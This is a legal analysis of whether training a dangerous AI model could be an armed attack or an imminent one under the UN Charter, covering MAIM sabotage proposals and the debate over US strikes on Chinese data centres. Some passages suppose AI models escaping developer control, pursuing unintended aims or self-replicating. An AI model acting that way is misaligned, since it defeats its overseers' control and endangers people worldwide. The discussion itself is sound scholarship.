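# Whether training a dangerous AI model could be an armed attack or the imminent threat of one

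## What are an armed attack, a threat of force and a dangerous training run?

The law on the use of force is the branch of international law that determines when one state may use armed force against another. Its central text is the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN and binds almost every state. The Charter bans force between states, with two exceptions. A state may defend itself or an ally against an armed attack, and the Security Council, the UN body with primary responsibility for peace and security, may authorise force.

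Some researchers and strategists expect that future AI models will be able to do harm on the scale of nuclear or biological weapons, and that governments will want to stop their rivals from building them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that some leaders may come to consider sabotage or attacks on data centres. A state that bombed a data centre in another country would be using force, so it would need one of the two exceptions, Security Council authorisation or self-defence. The Council is unlikely to authorise force in the cases that matter most, because the United States and China lead the world in AI and each holds a veto. That leaves self-defence, which depends on whether training a model can be an armed attack or the imminent threat of one.

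### The Charter's thresholds

The drafters of the Charter used several terms that sound alike in ordinary speech and have quite different legal effects.

Article 2(4) requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against other states. Force is usually read to mean armed force, which excludes trade embargoes and political pressure. A state threatens force when it signals that it is ready to use it unlawfully, for example by announcing that it will invade unless its neighbour hands over a province. A state that uses or threatens force in this way breaks the law. Article 2(4) gives the injured state no right to respond with force, but that state may protest, go to court if a court has jurisdiction, or take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that stop short of force, such as withholding money it owes under a treaty.

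That right comes from Article 51, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". The victim may act alone or with allies. It must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it, adds that the force must be necessary and proportionate. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. On the Court's view, a state can suffer an unlawful use of force, such as a few shots across a border, and still have no right to respond with force.

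Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Security Council may find that a situation is a threat to the peace, a phrase the drafters left undefined, even if nobody has broken a rule. It can then order states to cut economic relations, transport, communications or diplomatic ties with the country concerned. If it considers such steps inadequate, it can authorise action by air, sea or land. Each of these decisions needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members. A single government that believes a situation threatens the peace gains no right to use force under this part of the Charter and can only bring the matter to the Council.

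Suppose a government masses missiles in a region already close to war. The Security Council could call that a threat to the peace and impose sanctions, even if the government has threatened nobody. If the government then tells a neighbour that it will fire unless the neighbour gives up territory, it has made a threat of force and broken Article 2(4). The neighbour may fire only once the government has launched its missiles or, in the view of many states, is about to.

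Much of the confusion in debates about AI comes from the word "threat". A model that could kill millions of people is a threat in the everyday sense. That alone does not make it a threat of force, which requires someone to signal an intention to attack. It becomes a threat to the peace in the Charter's sense only when the Security Council finds that it is one. Neither a threat of force nor a threat to the peace would by itself entitle one state to bomb another's data centre.

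### Force before an attack begins

Governments and scholars disagree about whether Article 51 allows any force before an attack starts. *Israel's Rising Lion* (2025), a post by Davit Khachatryan on the law blog Völkerrechtsblog, separates three readings. The strictest permits self-defence only once an attack is under way. A more permissive reading also covers imminent attacks, which have not begun but clearly are about to. The broadest would allow preventive force against a danger that may arise later, the argument George W. Bush's administration made for war against Iraq. Khachatryan treats the imminence reading as the current legal standard and preventive force as unlawful.

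Britain has long held the imminence view. The UK Attorney General said in *The modern law of self-defence* (2017) that Article 51 does not oblige a state to wait passively for an attack. By contrast, ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing states, declared in 2019 that Article 51 is "restrictive" and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it. *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025), an Opinio Juris commentary, takes the declaration to mean that an attack must already be in progress. That is a natural reading, but the passages the commentary quotes condemn "pre-emptive attack" without mentioning imminence, so it is debatable whether the movement meant to exclude self-defence against an imminent attack.

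Those who accept force against an imminent attack usually start from the *Caroline* incident. In December 1837 a British force crossed from Canada into the United States and seized the *Caroline*, a steamboat that American sympathisers had been using to supply rebels against British rule. The raiders set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. In letters between the two governments afterwards, the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Webster meant this as a demanding test, and lawyers still argue about how literally to apply it.

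States have shown little interest in settling the matter. Mexico and Brazil want the UN's committee on the Charter to discuss how states apply Article 51, which states had invoked at least 78 times in four years, but a United Nations *Draft report* (2025) records other delegations doubting that the committee is the right place. Governments' reactions to particular wars also reveal little about which reading they hold. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, most international lawyers saw no actual or imminent armed attack that would justify it, according to Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). Even so, many Western governments reacted mildly or with support, often without giving a view on the law.

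### What a training run produces

The AI models at issue here each consist of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A training run is the computation that finds the weights. Typically, the computers start with random weights, feed the model passages from an enormous collection of text, and have it predict what comes next. They measure how wrong each prediction was, calculate which small change to each weight would have made it less wrong, and make those changes. They repeat this with more text an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as writing software or solving mathematical problems, and the computers adjust the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. For the largest models, training can occupy tens of thousands of specialised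 chips for months.

A training run produces a set of computer files. The developers choose the data and the tasks, but they do not install each ability separately, and they learn what the model can do largely by testing it. A model meant for ordinary programming may turn out to be very good at finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid. Engineers need the same skill to repair those flaws. An outsider who sees a large data centre using a great deal of electricity can therefore infer that somebody may be training a powerful model, but learns little about its purpose.

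Anyone who has the model's files and suitable chips can copy the model and run it. The chips that trained it can begin running copies almost at once. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and whose owner then makes 10,000 copies of it. A state that finishes a model can run as many copies as its chips can support, whereas a state that finishes its first nuclear warhead has only one and still needs an aircraft or a missile to deliver it.

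Copies of a trained model need chips and electricity for as long as they run, and some kinds of harm also require laboratories, machines or human helpers. But a finished model can be put to use without a long period of manufacture and deployment. With conventional forces, that period is often when other governments see an attack coming. A model also takes actions during the later stages of training, normally inside closed test environments, so a sufficiently capable one could in principle cause harm before its training was complete.

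### Misuse and loss of control

In this report, a training run is dangerous if it could produce a model capable of catastrophic harm.

Misuse is harm that people direct a model to do. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise. A similar group might kill far more people if a capable model guided it through designing a pathogen, obtaining materials and spreading the pathogen. States can also misuse models, for instance to disable a rival's power grid or military communications.

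Loss of control is harm caused by a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend and that they cannot stop from doing so. It could happen through what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research and design their own successors faster than people can check the work. They believe that starting such a process at full speed would probably lead to loss of control, though they base this more on argument than on experiment. They say that loss of control is the least understood of the dangers they discuss, and that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages at large scale without risking the disaster the tests are meant to prevent.

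Some situations combine a deliberate choice with a loss of control. A person might release a model without safeguards and tell it to survive and spread, after which nobody, including that person, could regain control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues class this as loss of control.

The difference is legally important because misuse involves a person who decides to do harm, usually at a definite time and often to a definite victim, while an accidental loss of control may involve no such decision. The people who ran the training may have wanted only to develop better medicines, and may be among the first people killed.

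### Four cases

Four imagined training programmes separate the features that an ordinary armed attack combines. In each, training is still under way and nobody has used the model. Each also assumes that the finished model could do catastrophic harm and that other governments have good evidence of this. In a real dispute, governments would probably spend much of their time arguing about these two assumptions.

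1. The declared plan. A state trains a model and announces that it will use it to disarm a rival, which it names, by disabling the rival's nuclear forces and the networks that command them. Here the attacker, the victim and the hostile purpose are all known, and only the attack itself is missing.

2. The bid for superiority. A state trains a model to gain a lasting military lead and has no plan to attack anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme version of such a lead a "strategic monopoly": the state might locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher its rivals possess, so that their nuclear deterrents no longer protected them. The rivals fear what the state could do to them afterwards, whatever it intends now.

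3. The peaceful programme. A state trains a model for science and economic growth, but many experts expect it to lose control of the result. Nobody intends harm, and if harm comes it will fall on the whole world, including the state that did the training. How much risk such a state might accept is uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race could tolerate a chance of disaster above ten per cent.

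4. The unregulated company. A private company runs the same risk of losing control, in a state that does not regulate it. The government has not ordered the training, does not direct it and may know little about it. Of the four programmes this is the closest to how developers build the most capable models today, since private companies carry out most of the largest training runs, although some of their governments do regulate them to a degree.

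## Who says that training could be an attack, and why?

The claim that training could be an attack comes mostly from people who write about strategy and technology, not from governments or lawyers. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They predicted that powerful states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate them through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Six months later, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) added that pursuing such dominance "can be considered an act of war".

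### The argument in steps

Hendrycks and Khoja answer their critics one at a time and never set the whole argument out in order. It runs roughly like this:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence would have overwhelming power over every other state. It could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might find a way to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. (Strategic)
2. Rivals cannot rely on that state's promise to leave them alone. (Strategic)
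3. The state might also lose control of what it built, which would endanger its allies along with its rivals. (Strategic and technical)
4. Powerful states will therefore see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. (Strategic, although "imminent" is also a legal term)
5. A state that sabotages such a project is defending itself, and the state bidding for dominance is the aggressor. (Legal)

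Most of the published disagreement is about whether sole possession would bring so much power. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough, because if one state fully automated its AI research, the work might speed up so much that the other could never catch up.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more doubtful. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, and argues that building it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes be unworkable. CNAS and Hendrycks could both be right, because AGI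 requires less capability than superintelligence.

Even those who expect dominance describe several steps towards it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a leading state that interferes with its rivals' AI development and builds an economic, then industrial, and eventually military advantage. This matters legally because the state would have to make further decisions after the training run, such as whether to sabotage a rival or deploy a new weapon, and each would give other governments something more definite to judge than a running data centre.

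Hendrycks and Khoja observe that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, which is hard to dispute. The same was true when only the United States had atomic bombs, between 1945 and 1949, and it is true to some degree of promises by any state that gains a large military lead. But a state's inability to rule out an attack does not show that one is under way or imminent. If distrust were enough, a weaker state could lawfully attack almost any stronger one that it had reason to fear.

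Loss of control gives even friendly governments a reason to worry. IAPS argues that a superintelligence that escaped American control could disempower both the United States and China, which for China would be no better than American domination. But the phrase "act of war" fits this worry poorly, because Hendrycks and Khoja apply it to a bid for dominance. Of the four cases, it therefore covers at most the declared plan and the bid for superiority. The peaceful programme and the unregulated company might frighten other states just as much, but nobody in those cases is trying to dominate anyone.

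The argument from possession to imminence also has a gap. Hendrycks and Khoja predict how states will view a rival that has superintelligence. To justify an attack on a training run, they would need to show that the danger is in fact imminent, and that it is already so while the rival is still building the system.

### An older phrase than the Charter

"Act of war" comes from a time when states could lawfully go to war over many kinds of grievance, and a government might use the phrase for any conduct it meant to answer with war. The Charter's rules on force do not use it, but it survives in politics, where people use it mainly to signal anger or resolve. North Korea, for example, called the UN sanctions of December 2017 an act of war. The sanctions hurt its economy, but they were not an armed attack and gave it no right to fire on the countries that had voted for them.

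Hendrycks and Khoja call the threat of sabotage "self-defense" and say that it can be "proportionate and justified". They do not cite the Charter or say whether they regard training as a use of force, an armed attack or an imminent armed attack. Proportionality limits how much force a state may use once it has a right to use force, but does not establish that right. To reach a legal conclusion, their argument also needs the premise that building a system which would give a state decisive power is itself an armed attack or makes one imminent. The legal scholars Corn and Jensen take the contrary view.

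Hendrycks and Khoja accept that building superintelligence is "not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation", but they expect opinion to change as security officials grasp what is at stake. They note that nuclear deterrence by mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right about where opinion is heading, and one draft treaty already invokes Article 51. But by predicting that states will come to accept sabotage, they effectively concede that states have not accepted it so far.

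### Deterrence by sabotage

The "act of war" claim supports a wider proposal that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state will not race for superintelligence if it expects rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds.

Rivals would first spy on one another's AI projects and say which activities they would not tolerate. The main example is an intelligence recursion, which means handing AI research over to AI. If a state went ahead anyway, its rivals might covertly degrade its training runs, then launch more damaging cyberattacks and, if all else failed, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think these threats are credible because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and because security at most AI companies is lax. They also want governments to negotiate and to verify what their rivals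 are doing, so that enforceable agreements eventually replace the threat of sabotage.

Under MAIM, rivals act before they are attacked, whereas under mutual assured destruction a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states would disrupt projects they perceive as imminent threats, "not in response to an attack". On the strictest reading of Article 51, that rules out self-defence. The imminence reading leaves the question open, but inconsistent terms make it harder to answer. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "preventive sabotage", while Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular version of the argument, uses "preemptive sabotage". Lawyers usually distinguish the two because preventive force has much less legal support than preemptive force.

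The stages also differ in law. Unlike bombing a data centre, spying on one is not a use of force. Quietly corrupting a training run may also fall short of force, although it could still violate the other state's sovereignty. A government could therefore carry out the early stages of MAIM without invoking self-defence under Article 51, which it would need only for the most destructive stages.

If a state did rely on self-defence, it would have to report the sabotage to the Security Council, which would reveal its role. The International Court of Justice has said that a failure to report may suggest that the state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, count it as an advantage that MAIM can work even when nobody knows who carried out the sabotage.

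The best-known criticism came within days of the original paper, from three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is acting unilaterally and coercively, and that a rival threatening sabotage is only trying to preserve some balance of power.

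The reply is circular as a legal argument, though it has some force as a point about fairness. The Charter contains no exception for preserving the balance of power, and a threat to bomb is lawful only if the bombing itself would be. Unless training is an armed attack or the imminent threat of one, a government that announced it would bomb a rival's data centres would itself be making an unlawful threat of force.

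Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would work. A state loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so a determined government might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can be partial. Small interventions could push a rival towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. They add that if the rival protected its data centres and refused to negotiate, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

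That last inference is weak. A government whose rivals have threatened its data centres has good reason to protect them, whatever it plans to do with its AI. If that protection counted as proof of hostility, a state could threaten a rival's data centres and then use the rival's protection of them to justify an attack.

The RAND authors also worry that a state might attack too early because it misjudged its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race to build superintelligence, which they think would tempt states to strike with or without MAIM. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as policy, since a government that will consider sabotage anyway may do less damage if everyone knows what would provoke it. But it does not show that a strike would be lawful.

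Mazarr and Mueller have since looked for alternatives to either striking a rival or submitting to it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience, so that a country could withstand a rival developing AGI. If such measures would work, they also weaken the legal case for force, because a state may use force in self-defence only when nothing less would protect it.

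### Planning for strikes on Chinese data centres

The idea of attacking data centres reached a much wider public in late summer 2026. On 27 August, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program and a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes considers what the United States and China might do if AGI existed or were imminent, without predicting whether it will arrive.

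One of the nine recommendations in the published summary is that the United States run a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Two others are to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels on AI with China. The summary warns that the race could increase the risk of military conflict, but it does not mention bombing.

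Press accounts of the full study go further. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes its claims that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". A French report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, includes the caveat that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary that draws on the South China Morning Post, reports that Stokes listed preventive strikes before China had AGI among the options. It adds that Stokes said at an online event on 3 September that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence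 they would need to justify such action.

These accounts describe a proposal to plan for strikes, not to carry them out. Some headlines omitted that distinction, including that of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The reported remarks also do not amount to a claim that Chinese training would be an armed attack, since military planners routinely study operations that would be unlawful in most circumstances. But what intelligence would justify a strike is partly a legal question, and evidence that China was close to AGI would not be legally sufficient. The United States would also need evidence that China was about to attack.

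William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a non-profit in Washington, made a similar point in political terms. According to a commentary on 华侨网, he thinks it would be extremely reckless to strike data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future, and that doing so could start a war between two nuclear powers. The commentary also argues that technological competition is no reason for war. Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, threatened that China would respond to such a strike by firing missiles at the American mainland, according to 三立新聞網's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, a Taiwanese news report. Hu does not speak for the government, but his threat shows how easily the legal roles could reverse. If training is not an armed attack, a large strike on the data centres probably is one, and China would have the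 right of self-defence.

### What governments have said

Hendrycks and Khoja name no government that regards training as an armed attack, and the reporting on Stokes's proposals mentions none either. 华侨网, though hostile to the CNAS study, points out that a think tank's report is not a US government decision. In public, the US and Chinese governments have moved towards talks. CNAS notes that their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussion.

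In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iranian state media said Iran hit the Bahrain site because it supported US military operations. That justification concerns what may be targeted in a war already under way, and it would apply equally to a data centre that had never trained an AI model.

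## Can building a weapon, without using it, be an armed attack?

A state that builds a missile has gained a means of attack, but it attacks only when it fires the missile at another state. To call a training run an armed attack, one must show either that building a weapon can itself be an attack, or that with AI, building and using the weapon can be a single act. The first claim has very little support in the law, while the second is harder to dismiss.

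### What makes force an armed attack

The leading judgment is *Nicaragua v. United States* (International Court of Justice, 1986). In the 1980s, the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It also mined Nicaraguan waters and attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base. When Nicaragua sued, the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaraguan attacks, so the court had to decide what an armed attack is.

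An armed attack must first involve force. The Court held that arming and training the contras involved the threat or use of force, but that merely giving them money did not, although it unlawfully interfered in Nicaragua's affairs.

The force must also be grave enough, which the Court judged by its "scale and effects". Sending an armed band into another country is an armed attack if the same operation by regular troops would have been one, rather than "a mere frontier incident". The Court set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The 55 members of the African Union have since added some detail, quoted in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of how governments apply the law on force to cyber operations. They say scale includes how long an attack lasts, what and where its targets are, and which weapons the attacker uses, while effects are the extent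 of the damage.

Finally, the force must be directed against another state. A government that explodes a nuclear device deep under its own desert does not commit an armed attack, even though the explosion releases an enormous amount of energy.

The United States rejects part of this and has long held that every unlawful use of force, however small, is an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam call that position an outlier. The disagreement matters a good deal for border skirmishes but hardly at all for training runs, because on either view an armed attack requires that somebody has used force.

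The judges expressed no view on whether a state may act against an imminent attack, because neither side had raised the question. Their judgment is therefore much more useful for deciding what counts as an attack than for deciding how early a state may respond to one.

### Weapons for rebels

Between July 1979 and early 1981, arms passed intermittently through Nicaragua to the armed opposition in El Salvador. The Court was not satisfied that Nicaragua's government was responsible for them. It also held that, if the government had been responsible, supplying these weapons would not have been an armed attack on El Salvador, even when the flow was at its peak.

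A weapon that a state builds and keeps at home is further from doing harm than the weapons in that case, which were going to people who were already fighting. The comparison is inexact, though, because rebels decide for themselves when to shoot, whereas a state that builds its own weapon can also choose to use it. The ruling therefore does not prove that making a weapon could never be an attack, but it shows that the Court was reluctant to treat supplying weapons as equivalent to using them.

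Giving a finished AI model to insurgents abroad would be much closer to the facts of the case than merely training one. If the insurgents used the model to fight, the state that supplied it might well have used force unlawfully, but under the Court's reasoning it would not have carried out an armed attack.

The judgment also bears on the argument from dominance. A 1956 treaty between the two countries allowed each to take measures necessary to protect its "essential security interests". The Court accepted that the phrase covered defence against an armed attack, but said that such interests extend well beyond armed attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that a rival's sole possession of superintelligence would endanger a state's security, but on the Court's reasoning that danger would not by itself make it an armed attack.

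### The acts that states listed in 1974

The nearest thing to an official list of attacks is the UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression*, which states adopted by consensus in 1974 to guide the Security Council. "Aggression" and "armed attack" are separate terms in the Charter, but they overlap heavily, and the Court took its wording on armed bands from this text. The list covers:

- invading, attacking or occupying another state's territory
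- bombarding it or using any weapons against it
- blockading its ports or coasts
- attacking its armed forces
- keeping troops in a country in breach of the terms on which it admitted them
- letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression against a third
- sending armed bands to carry out comparably grave acts, or being substantially involved in sending them

Making weapons is not on the list, although the drafters were aware of how dangerous weapons had become. The preamble refers to "the existence of all types of weapons of mass destruction" as a reason why aggression is so dangerous. At the time, several states were enlarging nuclear arsenals that could already have destroyed their rivals.

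Some of the listed acts need not hurt anyone, which could support the opposite view. A navy can blockade a port without firing, and troops can stay peacefully in another country after their permission to be there ends. But in both cases armed forces are already acting against another state or are on its territory, while a training run in the developer's own country involves neither.

The list of acts in the *Definition of Aggression* is not closed. The Security Council may decide that other acts are aggression, but the definition gives individual governments no similar power. The definition also leaves out threats, according to the United Nations' note on it, although most of its general wording comes from Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which does cover them. It would be odd if states had left out threatening to use a weapon but meant to include building one.

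### Why the law looks at effects

The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the UN Charter's rules on force apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon, so they also cover weapons invented after the Charter was written. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) therefore defines armed force as the use of any kind of weapon that produces the required effects. The clearest of these are injury to people and damage to property. In Buchan's view, the purpose of the rule is to stop states from using violence against one another.

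This approach is hard to apply to cyber operations. In 2007, hostile operations, mostly from Russian territory, hit networks across Estonia, a member of NATO. Because nothing had exploded and no soldier had crossed a border, government lawyers had no ready answer to whether this was force, let alone an armed attack.

Schmitt and Pakkam find that every state that has addressed when a cyber operation is a use of force decides by its consequences, which makes the form of the weapon less important. New Zealand, for example, would treat an operation that shut down a nuclear reactor's cooling and caused serious damage and deaths as an armed attack. A growing number of states accept that an operation can be force if it disables computers or deletes data, even with no physical damage. Norway says that digital sabotage of a country's banking system may qualify as force. The Netherlands cautions that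 states do not agree on whether an operation with very serious but purely non-material consequences can be an armed attack.

States' positions on cyberattacks have stretched the idea of a weapon a long way, and anyone who argues that AI calls for a new reading of the Charter can fairly cite them as a precedent. But even the broadest of these positions concerns an effect on the victim, such as a reactor failing or banks ceasing to work. No state in the survey treats merely writing the attacking software as a use of force.

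Buchan goes further. He reads state practice as showing that placing attack software inside another country's networks is not a use of force, however large the intrusion, and he thinks the same of sending an AI-enabled military system into its territory. Either might still be an unlawful threat. He relies partly on an analogy with military aircraft, since in 1960 the Security Council rejected a Soviet proposal to condemn an American U-2 spy flight as aggression. Council votes during the Cold War are weak evidence of what the law was, and some scholars think that sending troops into a country can be force even if they harm nobody. But if Buchan is right, placing attack software inside another state's power grid is not yet a use of force, and training a model outside that state would be much further from being one.

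### Applying the test to a training run

During a training run, chips use electricity, give off heat and repeatedly change the numbers in a file, but nothing breaks outside the data centre. Scale in the legal test means the scale of the violence, so the run's cost does not count towards it, even if it is billions of dollars.

The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of cyber law by international experts, offers a more detailed way to check this. It lists factors that states are likely to weigh when an operation causes no obvious physical harm, including severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, military character, the degree of state involvement, and whether the law normally permits such conduct. Only severity can settle the matter alone. A training run has so far done no harm, intrudes into nobody's systems and is normally lawful. Any harm would come later, usually through further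 decisions. Military character and state involvement might count against the declared plan or the bid for superiority, but both are absent in the case of the unregulated company.

The best argument that building a weapon can itself be an armed attack draws on how some governments describe consequences. Australia counts direct and indirect consequences that are "intended or reasonably expected", and Iran includes damage that is logically probable. If experts reasonably expect a model to cause a catastrophe, training it may already qualify as an armed attack.

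These statements are about operations against another state's systems. They make sense for malicious code that has already been released and will shut down a hospital tomorrow, since the victim should not have to wait for patients to die before calling it force. It is a much bigger step to count harm that will occur only if somebody later decides to attack. On that reading, building a bomber would be a use of force, because air forces can be expected to use bombers in attacks.

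In December 2024 the General Assembly said that international law, including the Charter, applies "throughout all stages of the life cycle" of military AI, which presumably includes training. But it limited this to matters that international law already governs, so the resolution does not make training a use of force. The ban on force applies during training as it does in a tank factory, where it forbids uses of force but does not treat making tanks as a use of force.

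### Corn and Jensen on China's AI programme

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, give the most direct legal treatment in *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023). They examine whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI, and whether China's AI programme could itself justify self-defence. They find it "extremely unlikely" that China's development of AI would count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States.

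Their summary in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, states this conclusion briefly and focuses more on sabotage, but the rest of their analysis helps to explain it. They accept self-defence against imminent attacks, so they are not relying on the strictest reading of Article 51. They also think that even poisoning China's data, by secretly corrupting it so that models learn the wrong things, would probably not be a use of force. If damaging another country's data is not a use of force, it is hard to see how collecting data and training on it at home could be.

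They add that in most cases China's AI research is not a prohibited intervention either. Intervention here means coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself, and research does not normally coerce anyone. That makes countermeasures harder to justify, because they require a prior breach by the other side.

Corn and Jensen think that the United States could use carefully designed cyber sabotage to slow China's programme without breaking international law, although some forms of sabotage might amount to unlawful coercion. Their view gives some support to the quieter stages of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but it does not support bombing.

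It is less certain how far their conclusion extends. They were writing about China's general effort to lead the world in AI by 2030 and overtake American technology, which most resembles the bid for superiority. They were not considering a model that experts expect to kill millions of people, or a government that has announced whom it will disarm. The declared plan would give lawyers more to argue about, but the case would rest on the announcement rather than on the building of the model. Lawyers would argue over whether an attack was imminent or the state had made an unlawful threat.

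### How little the Charter says about making weapons

In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025), Asaf Lubin argues that lawyers have neglected the preparation for war, which the Latin phrase refers to, and need to regulate it better. He would therefore have every reason to cite a rule against developing dangerous weapons in peacetime if one existed.

He gives several examples of preparations that might break the Charter's rules. Moving ammunition to a border could be a threat of force. Arming foreign groups could be unlawful intervention, and planting software in a foreign network could violate sovereignty. His examples do not include a state developing a weapon on its own territory. He finds the Charter's rules ineffective at governing military preparations, especially those that rely on new technology.

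The main rule on new weapons that he discusses comes from the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. It requires states to check whether using a new weapon would be lawful. The United States, India, Iran and Israel are not parties to the treaty. Only a handful of the 174 states that are parties have said publicly that they carry out such reviews. The reviews concern how soldiers may use a weapon, and failing to carry one out is not an attack on anyone.

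The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, allows the court to prosecute leaders for planning or preparing an act of aggression. But this rule concerns the guilt of individuals, and it applies only if the aggression takes place. Other treaties ban making particular weapons, such as biological ones. A state that broke such a ban would be acting unlawfully, but the breach would not by itself be an armed attack.

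### If building and launching were one event

So far, someone has always had to decide whether to attack with a weapon after it was made. A model able to act on its own might remove that later decision. Suppose engineers begin a training run knowing that the model will eventually become able to escape their control and disable a rival's power grid, and that it will then do so. Nobody will order the attack, so one could argue that the engineers attacked when they started the run, just as someone who lights a long fuse has already set off the bomb.

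Lubin comes closest to this argument. He imagines a drone fleet trained on data from battles in open countryside. When an army uses it in a city, the system flags people repairing rooftop antennas as suspicious and produces so many alerts that commanders approve strikes they have barely checked. Lubin asks when the law should intervene, given that the development and "inevitable deployment" of such a system are parts of "one continuous violation". The same reasoning could apply to an armed attack, although Lubin is writing about unlawful killing during a war, not what starts one, and says he wants to move beyond the time limits in existing law.

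There is already some case law on weapons that need no order to fire. A naval mine explodes when a ship comes near it, perhaps months after it was laid. In the Nicaragua case, the Court counted the American mine-laying as a use of force. Those mines did damage ships, so the judgment does not settle whether laying them would have been enough alone. Still, the relevant act was placing the mines where Nicaragua's shipping would meet them, and nobody suggested that manufacturing them was a use of force.

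Unlike a minefield, dormant attack software normally waits for a command. This may be why it is easier to accept Buchan's view that planting such software is not yet force than to say the same of laying mines. The answer seems to depend on whether the state has put the weapon where it can do harm and has given up its last chance to decide whether it does.

Connecting a model to outside systems and letting it act would usually be the equivalent of laying the mine. Developers normally train models in closed environments, so taking this step is a separate decision. If a state instead let a model practise on a rival's real power grid, it would be carrying out cyber operations, which lawyers could judge by the damage they did. Any attack would consist of those operations, and they would not make the rest of the training an attack.

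A model might also escape during training. Lighting a fuse is a poor comparison for running that risk, because a fuse burns towards a known explosion. Developers generally do not know whether a model will escape, when it might happen or what it would do afterwards, and they can usually stop the run in the meantime. A one in ten chance of catastrophe would be an appalling risk, but it would not make the catastrophe part of the act of training.

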